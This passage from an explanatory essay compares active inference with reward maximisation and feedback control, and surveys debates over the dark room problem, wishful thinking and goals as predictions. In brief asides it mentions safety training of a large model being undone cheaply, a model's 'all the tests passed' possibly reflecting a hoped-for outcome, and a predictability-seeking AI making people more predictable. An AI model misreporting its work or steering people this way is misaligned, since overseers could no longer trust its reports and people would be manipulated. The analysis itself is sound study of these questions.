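The active inference agent picks the first plan, even though the second is less likely to leave the room cold. A maximiser with ln P*(o) as its utility would pick the second plan, which has an expected log-preference of −0.127, compared with −0.545 for the first. Guaranteed warmth would be best for the maximiser. For the active inference agent, it would be worse than either plan, with a higher risk of 0.105, and the ideal plan would give warmth with a probability of exactly 0.9.

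This odd taste for occasional cold is a form of curiosity, as a rearrangement of the same formula shows:

G(π) = −(expected log-preference) − (expected information gain)

Information gain is the amount that the observation is likely to reveal about the hidden state. The agent does not know whether the first plan will warm the room, and it will find out from the thermometer. The information gain is therefore 0.50, compared with 0.06 for the second plan, where the result is nearly certain in advance. Now suppose that the agent already knows what state the room will be in. The only uncertainty comes from a noisy thermometer, which will read "warm" with probability 0.8 under one plan and 0.99 under the other. The agent would learn nothing about the room from the reading under either plan. The scores become 0.545 and 0.127, and the agent picks the second plan, as the maximiser does. The agent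 matches its preferred distribution only when the uncertainty is about the world.

### Wanting a reading or wanting a state

Another version of the formula defines the preferences over hidden states. The risk becomes KL[Q(s | π) || P*(s)], and the ambiguity stays the same. The agent then aims for the room to be warm, as far as it can tell, rather than for the thermometer to read "warm". *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) points out that this version is KL control, an existing method from control theory, with ambiguity added.

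Researchers have often moved between the two versions, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the condition for doing so. The risk over states equals the risk over observations plus a third quantity, which measures how much the agent's predictions and preferences differ about which state an observation indicates. The paper assumes that this quantity is close to zero. The assumption fails for a plan to put a lamp beside the thermometer, because the agent's preferences associate a warm reading with a warm room, while its model predicts a warm reading in a cold room.

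Active inference also does not yet have one agreed objective, so a designer has to choose one. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) derives all four common formulas for expected free energy from a single definition. However, no published argument justifies that definition, and it allows only preferences over observations that fit the agent's model of its sensors. If a thermometer is wrong a fifth of the time, for example, it cannot read "warm" more than 80 per cent of the time even in a room that is always warm, so an agent could not consistently prefer warm readings with probability 0.9. A second definition has a justification, but it yields only two of the formulas, both with preferences over states.

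### Why matching differs from maximising

*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) describes the difference between active inference and ordinary reinforcement learning mathematically. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of outcomes. Each extra percentage point in the probability of being warm adds the same amount to the score, so an agent that maximises reward keeps raising that probability. Expected free energy contains an entropy term, which makes it a curve with its lowest point between 0% and 100%.

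They also show that, at each stage of planning, the agent can treat its objective as a reward for reaching each state. Apart from a constant, this reward is the log-preference for the state minus the log-probability of reaching it under the current plan. A state therefore becomes less rewarding as the plan makes it more likely. In the heating example, under the plan with a 0.99 chance of warmth, the reward for warmth is ln 0.9 − ln 0.99, or about −0.1, and the reward for cold is ln 0.1 − ln 0.01, or about 2.3. The agent shifts towards cold until the chance of warmth falls to 0.9, where the two rewards are equal.

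Reinforcement learning algorithms can still solve such problems if they recalculate the rewards after each change of plan. The difference from active inference is in what the agent aims at, and under some conditions even this difference disappears because minimising expected free energy also maximises reward.

### Soft and hard preferences

The more sharply an active inference agent's preferences peak, the more closely it resembles a maximiser. If the agent in the heating example has preferences that give warmth a probability of 0.999, the risk becomes 0.88 for the less reliable plan and 0.014 for the more reliable one, so it now picks the more reliable plan.

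Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared hard preferences, which put nearly all of the probability on one state, with soft preferences, which spread it over several. Their agents started in one corner of a grid of nine squares and had to reach the opposite corner in four moves, without knowing at first what each move did. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed. Agents with soft preferences gave more probability to squares nearer the target. Some agents of each type also had a separate preference distribution for every time step, which marked out a route. The paper calls this goal shaping. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

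The agents with hard preferences and a marked route did best, and all ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and a marked route learned more slowly and still failed occasionally after the main period of learning. Agents without a marked route made more mistakes, and their success rate fell sharply at around episode 50 before recovering. Among these agents, soft preferences worked slightly better than hard ones. These agents also discovered all six routes, so they might cope better if one were blocked.

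Torresan and colleagues traced some of the failures to the risk term, which can favour plans that the agent has hardly tried. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.92 to the target corner and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. If the agent has learned a four-move route to the target, it predicts with certainty that it will be on a wrong square after each of the first three moves, at a risk of 4.6 each time, and on the right square after the fourth, at a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If it has no idea where another four-move plan leads, its prediction is spread evenly over the nine squares, and the risk is 1.9 per move, or 7.6 in total. The risk term therefore favours the unfamiliar plan over the one that the agent has learned will reach the target.

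In the experiment, a separate term that penalised uncertain plans partly offset this effect. The agents also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step, so one badly scored plan seldom determined the move. Softer preferences reduce the problem too. But a designer who wrote "be at the target" as a single sharp preference could get an agent that wanders off, for reasons that are not obvious from the preference. Torresan and colleagues say that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function.

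### How well active inference agents perform

Advocates see active inference as a better basis than reinforcement learning for machines that act in the physical world. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that a single objective for perception, learning and control suits robots in changing conditions, and that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to handle uncertainty about its reward function. However, *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) says that the theory had previously brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods, and that most attempts had rederived familiar methods of exploration. It reports substantial gains from a new method that adds ideas from active inference to an algorithm that learns the distribution of returns an action might bring.

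*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent from the company VERSES that learns simple video games from the images on the screen. Its designers built in assumptions about objects, for instance that they move along smooth paths and only occasionally affect one another. The agent and two strong reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, each played ten games for 10,000 steps per game. The VERSES agent had the highest average score in six games, tied for the highest in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. It had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

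The agent's advantage more likely came from its assumptions about objects than from expected free energy. The planner adds expected information gain to a reward term, and when the researchers removed the information gain, the average score rose in eight of the ten games. They explain that curiosity sometimes drew the agent into situations that were informative but lowered its score.

Curiosity mattered much more in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026), where an agent learned four standard control tasks from scratch. In each task, the agent starts at rest at the bottom, has to swing back and forth to build up energy, and gets no information about where the goal is until it reaches it. The table gives the percentage of time each agent spent at the goal in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs. The strongest competing method was PETS with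 a curiosity bonus tuned separately for each task. PETS is a reinforcement learning method that also plans with a learned model.

| Task | Active inference | Same agent without information gain | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 33 | 32 |
| Acrobot | 21 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 89 | 89 | 42 | 5 |

In the first three tasks, the agent without information gain could not plan far enough ahead to reach the goal. Every plan looked equally good, so it stayed near where it started. In the cart-pole task, even random actions often swing the pole upright, so the agent found the goal without information gain. The mountain car result is weak evidence, because a car that moves at random does almost as well.

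Nuijten and de Vries call their results a proof of concept. The agent retrains its model on all its data every 100 steps, which would be hard at a larger scale. When they put walls close to the cart, the agent failed in all six attempts because its model could not represent a collision. Every competing method also failed all six. Milosevic and colleagues also note that expected free energy remains hard to use at scale, and that agents can end up repeating a single action.

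These results are better evidence for curiosity than for writing goals as distributions. Nuijten and de Vries give their agent the task's reward function and set the preference for each observation in proportion to the exponential of its reward. The log-preference is then the reward, and the agent's information gain concerns only the workings of its model. The agent therefore maximises expected reward plus a bonus for learning. Once it knew how the heating worked, its score would give it no reason to choose a 0.8 chance of warmth over a 0.99 chance.

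### Language models as atypical active inference agents

*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) proposes an active inference agent that uses a language model as its world model and has preferences instead of an engineered reward. Wen's example is a laboratory assistant that prefers not to spill corrosive chemicals and so measures the acidity of a sample before adding anything to it.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models already fit most of the theory. Training corresponds to perception, since the model receives text and adjusts to predict it better. The model's outputs correspond to actions, because people post them on the web, carry out the plans in them, feed them to other software and are persuaded by them.

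This view offers an explanation of why language models hallucinate, or present false information as fact. Kulveit and colleagues compare training to a life spent overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. If someone draws a sword and denounces heretics, the listener cannot tell whether the scene comes from history, a fantasy story or a video game, and has to be ready for all three. A system that learned this way would not separate fact from fiction as sharply as an animal that has only sensed one world from one position.

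The atypical part is the loop from action back to learning. Someone who moves a hand sees it move at once. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of language models about once a year, and the effects of the previous generation's outputs mostly did not feed back into the training of the next. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways in which the loop could close, from loosest to tightest:

1. A model's outputs spread across the web and end up in the training data of its successor.
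2. Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune its later versions.
3. The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' replies.

They treat web search and learning within a single conversation as minimal versions of the loop. An AI agent that runs a program and reads the error message perceives the result of its action, but it loses what it learned when the task ends unless later training incorporates it.

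Kulveit and colleagues predict that if the loop tightens, models will learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intends to make them more like agents. They also expect the models to become more self-aware. A person watching dozens of security cameras could wave a hand to find out which figure on the screens was them, and a model that saw the effects of its outputs could locate itself in a similar way.

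The paper offers no experimental support for these predictions, and the first depends on how the model is trained. A model that learns from a fixed archive cannot change the archive to make it easier to predict. Continuous learning would remove that obstacle, but ordinary next-word training would still only correct the model's predictions, not reinforce outputs that make users' later replies more predictable. Reinforcement learning does reinforce outputs for their consequences, but the goal then comes from a reward, as it does for a maximiser.

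## Objections to treating goals as predictions

A parent who says "I expect you home by ten" may be making a forecast or giving an order. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) observes that active inference rests on this ambiguity between prediction and intention, and coins the word "expectance" to cover both. Most objections to the theory concern its use of one concept for both. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists many of them in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023).

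### True by definition

Byrnes begins with the free energy principle, the mathematical description of things that persist. The principle is proved from the premise that a thing keeps itself intact and within certain bounds, so anything derived from the principle also follows from that premise. The premise holds for bacteria as well as for people, so it cannot imply anything specific about a human brain. Proponents accept that the principle is true by construction. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, describe their mathematics as formalising the truism that "systems will do what it is that they do on average".

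A statement can be true by definition and still be useful. Byrnes's example is Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from every symmetry in the laws of physics. A physicist who refused to use it would have to keep proving it again. But Byrnes has yet to see a claim about how the brain works that was easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it. He also suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by imagining a very simple thing that survives without behaving that way. An organism in a perfectly uniform environment would have no use for learning, so the principle cannot imply that organisms learn.

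Roman Leventov, who co-wrote *Predictive Minds*, argued in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that concepts that apply to any AI design are valuable because nobody knows what design the first human-level AI will have. He also cited DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which cultures of human or rodent neurons appeared to get better at the video game Pong within five minutes. He thought this would be hard to explain without the theory. Byrnes doubted that the neurons had learned anything. Even if they had, the result could support only active inference and not the free energy principle, because no result could contradict the principle. Leventov conceded that active inference is inspired by the principle but does not follow from it.

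The neuroscientist Jeff Beck defended the principle differently in the discussion below Byrnes' essay. He argued that it serves to define an agent, and that a definition does not have to be falsifiable. He compared the project with set theory, where mathematicians assumed that every property defines a set until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The idea that matter can hold beliefs might contain a similar contradiction, which only a formal definition would expose. Byrnes replied that someone who understands a robot's algorithm can predict what the robot will do without settling whether it is an agent.

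Beck is right about definitions in general, but a definition of an agent has to exclude some things. Friston and colleagues apply the free energy principle even to rocks, so Byrnes' charge stands. This means the principle cannot support a claim that an AI system is safe, because it holds equally for dangerous ones. Any such claim would have to rest on the extra assumptions in active inference.

### The thermostat quiz

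Byrnes also argues that a feedback controller is easier to understand as a feedback controller than as an active inference agent. He poses a quiz in which he asks what happens in different cases involving an ordinary on-off thermostat.

1. The thermostat's spring is a bit sticky.
2. Two thermostats control one heater, which runs only if both call for heat (AND).
3. Two thermostats control one heater, which runs if either calls for heat (OR).
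4. The heater can turn on only once an hour.

Anyone who thinks in terms of feedback can quickly work out how each change affects the room. The sticky spring makes the heater switch late in both directions, so the temperature swings more widely around the set point. The heater that can start only once an hour may leave the room cooling for a long time before it restarts. For the paired thermostats, assume a cold day and set points of 18 and 20 degrees. If the heater runs only when both call for heat (AND), it runs only below 18, so the room hovers around 18. If it runs when either calls for heat (OR), it runs whenever the room is below 20, so the room hovers around 20.

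In the language of active inference, each thermostat "predicts" its own set point. The obvious free energy for the pair adds up the two squared errors, with o as the temperature reading:

F = ½[(o − 18)² + (o − 20)²]

This is lowest at 19 degrees, which is the wrong answer for both circuits. Giving the thermostats different precisions moves the answer to some other point between 18 and 20, but it reaches 18 only if the second thermostat's precision is zero. A formula that works for AND contains a single prediction, the lower of the two set points:

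F = ½[o − min(18, 20)]²

For OR, the minimum becomes a maximum. The theory provides no way to tell which formula belongs to which circuit without first working out what the circuit does, which already answers the question.

Leventov replied that control theory suits systems that engineers design, but gives a very incomplete picture of human brains or of AI systems that developers train. He later agreed that describing a wall thermostat as an active inference agent is unhelpful, but maintained that it is not incorrect. The quiz settles the question for thermostats. To be useful for trained systems, the active inference description would have to predict something that a simpler one does not, and Leventov gave no worked example from AI.

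### Explicit and implicit predictions

Byrnes contrasts the thermostat in the quiz, which "predicts" only in a loose sense, with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The supercomputer makes an explicit prediction, a number produced today that is supposed to match a measurement tomorrow, and if the two differ, someone corrects the model. The thermostat's prediction is implicit, because nothing inside it represents tomorrow's temperature. Byrnes worries that using one word for both obscures the human cortex's ability to build explicit models and consult them when making plans, which a thermostat cannot do.

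Baltieri and Buckley's simulated car shows how much a goal can differ from a forecast. The agent "predicted" a quick return to the target. This prediction was usually false, and the controller worked only because the agent never corrected it.

Leventov objected that Byrnes had not defined his terms. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary by researchers sympathetic to the theory, comes close to defining them. It discusses the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. An outside observer can describe the governor as being a model of its environment, but the governor does not have a model with which to make inferences. Attributing a model to a system is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. Having a model may also let a system imagine situations that have not happened.

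With that amendment, Byrnes' distinction holds, and it roughly matches the one between reactive and planning controllers.

### Why updating beliefs differs from choosing actions

An agent can remove a prediction error by changing its prediction or by changing the world. One equation can cover both, but Byrnes argues that they need different algorithms. Suppose someone expects the drive to work to take 40 minutes and it takes 55. They now know what they should have predicted, but not whether another road would have been faster, because they did not take it. Correcting the forecast is supervised learning, in which every attempt comes with the right answer. Choosing the road is reinforcement learning, in which the agent finds out only how its own choice turned out.

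Feedback that doesn't include the right answer can be very slow to use. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, gives the example of a parent who offers a fussy toddler kiwi, then toast, then Vegemite. Each refusal rules out one food but gives no clue about which one the child would accept.

Leventov replied that perception exists to guide action, so researchers should study the two together, much as engineers study a pair of neural networks trained against each other. This is good advice, but it is compatible with Byrnes' claim, and Leventov accepted that real systems almost always implement the two separately.

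The simulated car suggests a better reply. Its controller turned speedometer errors directly into action, without trial and error, because it had a built-in expectation of how its actions would change the reading. An agent that already knows how its actions affect its senses can use an error to tell which way to act. Byrnes is right that an agent needs something more when it has to find this out, as in most problems that people want AI to solve. A planning agent can learn a model of the world from its prediction errors, but it must still search through plans, and those errors will not reveal a better plan that it overlooked.

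### The dark room

If an agent acts only to reduce prediction error, it should find somewhere dark, silent and unchanging and stay there, but people generally hate such places. This objection, known as the dark room problem, has produced the longest dispute about the theory. *The Problems with Prediction* describes it as a cluster of related concerns.

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), examine the usual replies. Hunger will not drive the agent out, because hunger is easy to predict. They quote Klein, who imagined lying in the dark and correctly predicting that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. Friston replies that people do not expect to occupy dark rooms, so being in one is surprising. Sun and Firestone grant that this gets the agent out, but object that the same kind of explanation could fit any behaviour. For example, one could say that people dance because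 they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare Friston's reply with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner claimed that people who talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them are reinforcing themselves, and Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation fits any behaviour.

In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette argues that Friston's reply leads to a dilemma. An agent can sit still and never find food, or search and find food a fifth of the time. If its expectations adapt to experience, it will come to expect these results. Sitting has a surprisal of zero and searching has an average surprisal of 0.50, so an agent that minimizes surprisal sits still and starves. If its expectation of food never adapts, Brette says, "prior" is only a name for a predefined action.

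The planning version of active inference escapes this dilemma because it uses two distributions. Suppose that the agent's preference for finding food stays fixed at 0.9 while its forecasts adapt freely. With no ambiguity about what counts as food, the expected free energy of each plan is just its risk:

sitting: ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30

searching: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

The agent goes out to search even though it expects to fail four times in five. Its preference specifies the goal but not the action, so if it learns of a place where searches succeed more often, it will go there instead.

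Seth, Millidge and colleagues argued in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent that has to keep prediction error low far into the future will accept more error now to reduce its uncertainty about how the world works. This curiosity appears as information gain in the formula for expected free energy, and they say it arises naturally from the mathematics. However, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which three of the same four authors wrote that year, concluded that the natural extension of free energy into the future discourages exploration.

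In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone complained that nobody had specified how long the long run is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, so almost any behaviour fits the theory. Yet some behaviour seems to fit none of these timescales. People reread poems they already love, and a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip. Sun and Firestone also imagined a more comfortable room, with a nutrient drip and a thermostat. It would satisfy all the body's fixed expectations, yet few people would choose to stay. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail.

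In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) simulated a car that moved because its model of the world was wrong in a useful way. They attribute the dark room paradox mainly to an assumption inherited from older theories of cognition, that agents should have accurate models of the world. This explanation fits the car but helps less with a planner, which needs accurate forecasts to compare its plans.

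A planner also stops being curious once it has learned how its surroundings work, because exploring further would give it no new information. After that, only its fixed preferences can keep it out of the dark room. The dark-room objection therefore holds against the bare theory, in which reducing prediction error is the only motive, but not if someone has given the agent suitable preferences.

### Two meanings of minimising prediction error

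Part of the dispute comes from using one phrase for two different kinds of agent. In one kind, the agent's goals are optimistic predictions about its own behaviour, such as "I will go out and look for food", and it acts to make them true. It doesn't consider how predictable its future will be. Its behaviour looks just like that of an agent that forms beliefs and then pursues what it wants.

The dark room objection applies only to an agent that plans to make its future observations predictable. Such an agent compares possible futures and picks the one in which its forecasts will be most accurate. It might study a textbook to predict better, or move into a dark room to have less to predict.

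Evidence that brains use the simpler mechanism of acting out predictions does not show that they also plan to reduce future surprise. Even if the brain moves an arm by predicting the arm's new position, people may not choose their careers, or anything else, to reduce future surprise. Seth and colleagues defend the more ambitious claim about planning, since they derive curiosity from the need to reduce prediction error in the long run.

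An AI that acts to fulfil a specific prediction could behave very differently from one that plans for predictability. A heating system that predicts 20 degrees and acts to make that true will keep correcting the temperature as guests come and go. A system that plans for predictability would do better in an empty house with the windows sealed, and with enough influence it would have a reason to make people more predictable too. An agent that minimises expected free energy compares its forecasts with a fixed preference distribution, so how far it simplifies its surroundings depends largely on those preferences.

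### Wanting without expecting

In December 2024 Byrnes added to his list the objection that someone can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it. He had not seen an answer that made sense to him. This objection matters more for safety than the dark room problem, because people who rely on an AI need to know whether it is describing the world or its goals.

Sun and Firestone describe someone who predicts that they will drink too much on an evening out, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions drive action, this prediction ought to make them drink more, and their friends, who now predict it too, ought to encourage them.

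Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), see no essential difference between desires and predictions, only differences in precision. A prediction works as a goal when its precision is high enough to resist contrary evidence, and as a belief when it gives way to that evidence. A hunger striker's ideals, for example, have more precision for a while than the signals from their stomach. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz turns a goal into a belief when she finds she is not very good at maths and lowers her expectation.

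*Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) points out that giving more precision to a prediction means giving less to the senses. One prediction therefore cannot be a belief and a desire at the same time. A speaker needs to know both where their tongue is and where it should go next, and people do correct their movements midway.

The simplified free energy from the heating example shows what happens when one number has to do both jobs. The agent's best estimate is an average of the reading o and the prior η, weighted by their precisions a and b:

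μ = (ao + bη) / (a + b)

If the agent's prior is 20 because it wants the room to be at 20, a stronger desire for warmth makes it believe the room is already warmer. With an accurate reading of 16 and equal precisions, it estimates 18. If the prior's precision b is three times the reading's precision a, it estimates 19, and if b is nine times a, it estimates 19.6.

This is wishful thinking, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent a bad controller. The gap between the reading and the estimate drives action, and that gap grows as the estimate becomes less accurate. The simulated car held its speed well even though its estimate never left the target. Wishful thinking becomes a problem when a system uses the same estimate for anything else. If the heating agent also had to report whether the boiler had failed, it would describe a room at 19.6 degrees. Unlike sensor tampering, this fault leaves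 the reading correct and distorts only the estimate.

Planning can introduce wishful thinking in another way, if the agent assumes the outcome it wants and infers its actions from that. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that perception conditions on observations the agent has made, whereas this naive kind of planning conditions on observations the agent only desires. Suppose a driver can cross a bridge that is open half the time, or take a longer road that gets them there on time in 60 per cent of cases. If they assume they will cross the bridge and arrive on time, they can infer that the bridge is open. If they then treat this inference as a fact, they will choose the bridge, which is the worse route.

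Kulveit regards the mixture as a real feature of human minds. He told Filan that the theory predicts some wishful thinking by default. Someone who hopes to see a friend may more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. He suggested that much of human thought lies between pure prediction and prediction that assumes some of one's goals will come true. This could explain many of the biases that psychologists usually list separately. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that optimism can be useful. Confident expectations of relief produce placebo effects, and depression seems to go with both greater realism and weaker motivation. These observations suggest that hopes influence beliefs, but this could also happen in a brain with separate systems for the two, if one system affected the other.

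Byrnes agrees that people are prone to wishful thinking, but is struck by how little of it they do. They don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find a giant wad of cash. His explanation is that the brain's model of the world learns only from whether its sensory predictions come true, while a different system learns how rewarding each situation is. Someone can then go to work because they want money, without that desire changing what they expect to see in their wallet. If rewards could also adjust the model of the world, an agent could learn to believe whatever was most rewarding to believe. Byrnes therefore thinks that putting beliefs and desires into one framework makes the problem of wishful thinking worse.

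The best reply is that the planning version of active inference already separates beliefs from desires. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) identify beliefs with the agent's probabilities for hidden states, which it updates on evidence, and desires with its prior preferences over observations. An agent can then believe that the room is cold while preferring it warm, just as the agent in the food example gave success a probability of 0.2 in its forecast and 0.9 in its preferences. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) also argue that the theory is compatible with everyday talk of beliefs and desires, although its mathematics has no term called desire.

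Proponents do not all agree on how desire relates to prediction. Friston co-wrote both *Controlled Optimism*, which denies any essential difference between desires and predictions, and the 2026 paper, which depends on such a difference. *Born to act* (2025) still equates desire with prediction, while *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) explains desire by "first priors", which take priority over other predictions.

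Byrnes' objection defeats the version with a single prediction. It does not defeat the version with two distributions, one for beliefs and one for preferences, but the preferences in that version are not really predictions. They are scores written as probabilities, and the agent does not expect the outcomes it prefers to occur. Keeping the two distributions separate helps the designer, because an inspector can check that evidence changes only the beliefs and that preferences never enter the estimate of the present state.

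Language models are a harder case, because their forecasts and their actions come from the same output. Kulveit suggested to Filan that the later stages of training fix in place some of a model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, and that these beliefs work somewhat like goals. Filan doubted that the beliefs were very deep, since undoing the safety training of a very large model cost less than a hundred dollars in 2024. If Kulveit is right, a sentence such as "all the tests passed" could be partly a report of what happened and partly a prediction of what a successful assistant would write, and a user could not separate the two from the sentence alone.

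## Controllers, satisficers and maximisers

If the preferences in active inference are scores written as probabilities, an agent that plans with them may just be a maximiser. Powers' controllers may be maximisers too, because one can rewrite a reference value as a score that peaks at that value. It matters whether the difference is only notational, because many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous assume that it maximises something.

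### Three ways to heat a room

In 2015 Vaniver, the blogger who summarised Powers' book, compared three systems that each act on a single variable. Applied to a heater, they are:

- a maximiser, which picks the output that makes the room as warm as possible
- a lazy satisficer, which picks the smallest output that gets the room to a threshold
- a controller, which sets its output in proportion to the error.

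A satisficer seeks any outcome above its threshold and is indifferent to how far above it the outcome is. Vaniver's version is lazy because it also saves effort. Without that addition, a satisficer with a threshold of 20 degrees would accept 40.

The table shows the resulting room temperatures on three days. The threshold and the reference are both 20 degrees, the controller's gain is 9, and the equipment can heat or cool the room by up to 30 degrees.

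| Room with no heating | Maximiser | Lazy satisficer | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55 | 25 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| −20 | 10 | No output is enough | 10 |

On the warm day the controller cools the room, while the satisficer does nothing. On the coldest day no output reaches the threshold, so the satisficer's rule doesn't determine what it does, while the controller runs at full power because its error is large. Vaniver illustrated this with a story from a workshop on AI and ethics. A researcher had built a simulated robot that provably saved a person from falling into a hole whenever it could find a plan that worked. An audience asked why the robot didn't try anyway when it knew it would fail. A maximiser or a satisficer has no reason to make a hopeless attempt, but a controller's effort depends on the size of the problem, not on the chance of solving it.

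### Umbrellas or the sun

Vaniver also recalled a conversation about an AI in charge of street lighting. Someone suggested that it might destroy the sun to stop the streets from getting too bright, and Vaniver suggested that it might buy some umbrellas instead. In a proportional controller, twice as much excess light produces twice as much output, so a street that is slightly too bright produces only a small response. Vaniver thought that knowing what equipment a system can operate might sometimes predict its behaviour better than knowing its goal.

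Vaniver warned that this reassurance no longer holds once an optimiser chooses the actions. A program that searches for ways to darken a street may find a method its designers never considered, and the size of the error doesn't limit how drastic that method is. The equipment may not limit it much either, since even if an AI can only send text, the people who read the text can do almost anything.

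### The case for equivalence

The wall thermostat behaves exactly like a maximiser that finds heating costly. Give each output o the score

score = −(r − p)² − o²/G

where r is the reference, p the perceived temperature and G the gain. On the 10-degree day with a gain of 9, the thermostat's output of 9 leaves an error of 1 and scores −(1 + 81/9), or −10. Outputs of 8 and 10 both score about −11.1. For any weather, the output with the highest score is G(r − p), which is the thermostat's own rule.

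Keramati and Gutkin (2014) give a more general result in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They wanted to connect two accounts of animal behaviour, one in which animals keep their bodies near set points and one in which they seek reward. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set points, for variables such as temperature and blood sugar. An outcome's homeostatic reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive, so an outcome that increases the drive has a negative reward.

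Their theorem concerns an animal that discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ below 1. For any route that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The starting drive is fixed, so the route that collects the most reward is also the one with the least deviation. For example, take three routes that bring the drive from 10 to 0 in two steps, with γ at 0.9:

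- Through 4, the rewards are 6 and 4, and the total is 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6.
- Through 8, the rewards are 2 and 8, and the total is 9.2.
- Through 30, the rewards are −20 and 30, and the total is 7.

Without discounting, all three routes would total 10, even though the last might kill the animal. Only the starting and final states would affect the total, because a later recovery would fully offset any deviation.

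The theorem also requires that all reward come from reducing drive. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food as carrying a fixed bonus T on top of the reward for a portion of size K. If drive is the square of the deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 8 on portions of 2 units is equivalent to raising it by 2. Their simulated animal overate but still settled, at a level above its true set point.

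A homeostatic agent that learns can act before an error occurs. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with homeostatic reward learned the same response. A thermostat could not, because it responds only to a temperature error, and there is none when the cue appears.

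The equivalence extends to active inference. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, turn rewards into preferences as Nuijten and de Vries do, but first multiply each reward by a number β, which sets how sharply the preferences peak. If a warm room earns 1 and a cold one earns 0, a β of 2.2 gives warmth a preferred probability of 0.9, and a β of 6.9 gives it 0.999. When the agent can observe the state of the world directly, its expected free energy is then

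G(π) = −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of future states) + constant

The entropy term is a bonus for keeping the future varied. As β grows without limit, the agent comes to pick a plan with the highest expected reward and uses the bonus only to break ties. Da Costa and colleagues prove this for agents that know how their actions change the world and that infer its state exactly.

Even then, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of actions and does not allow for what the agent will learn on the way. For example, suppose a driver can take a motorway that gets them there on time in 80 per cent of cases, or go to a junction where one of two roads, each equally likely, will be open. Deciding in advance to turn left at the junction works half the time, as does deciding to turn right, so the standard agent takes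 the motorway. But a driver who goes to the junction and takes whichever road is open always arrives on time. Da Costa and colleagues show that a recursive version, called sophisticated inference, makes this kind of plan and can maximise reward over any finite number of steps.

### Acting like a maximiser and being one

Vaniver distinguishes two senses in which an agent can maximise utility. In the strong sense, the agent has a function for valuing outcomes, simulates the future and picks the action with the highest value. In the weak sense, an observer watches what the agent does and calls that the utility-maximising action. Every agent maximises utility in the weak sense, so knowing that an agent does so doesn't help predict its behaviour.

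The thermostat's score is a description of the weak kind. It fits the thermostat's behaviour as long as each unit of output warms the room by one degree. If the heater is rewired to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. An agent that actually computes the score, and knows about the rewiring, will instead reverse its output and hold the room at 19 degrees.

Keramati and Gutkin, and Da Costa and colleagues, describe agents that are closer to the strong sense, since they learn or search for behaviour that scores well. For such agents, calling the goal a set point, a preference distribution or a reward makes little difference. A controller can also behave like a maximiser. If its reference is 1,000 degrees, it will run an ordinary heater at full power for ever.

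After translation, systems can still differ in two ways: whether they search for actions, and whether their score stops rising at a level they can reach. The umbrella argument depends on the system not searching, so it doesn't settle whether a reachable goal also makes a searching agent modest.

### Why hitting the target may not be enough

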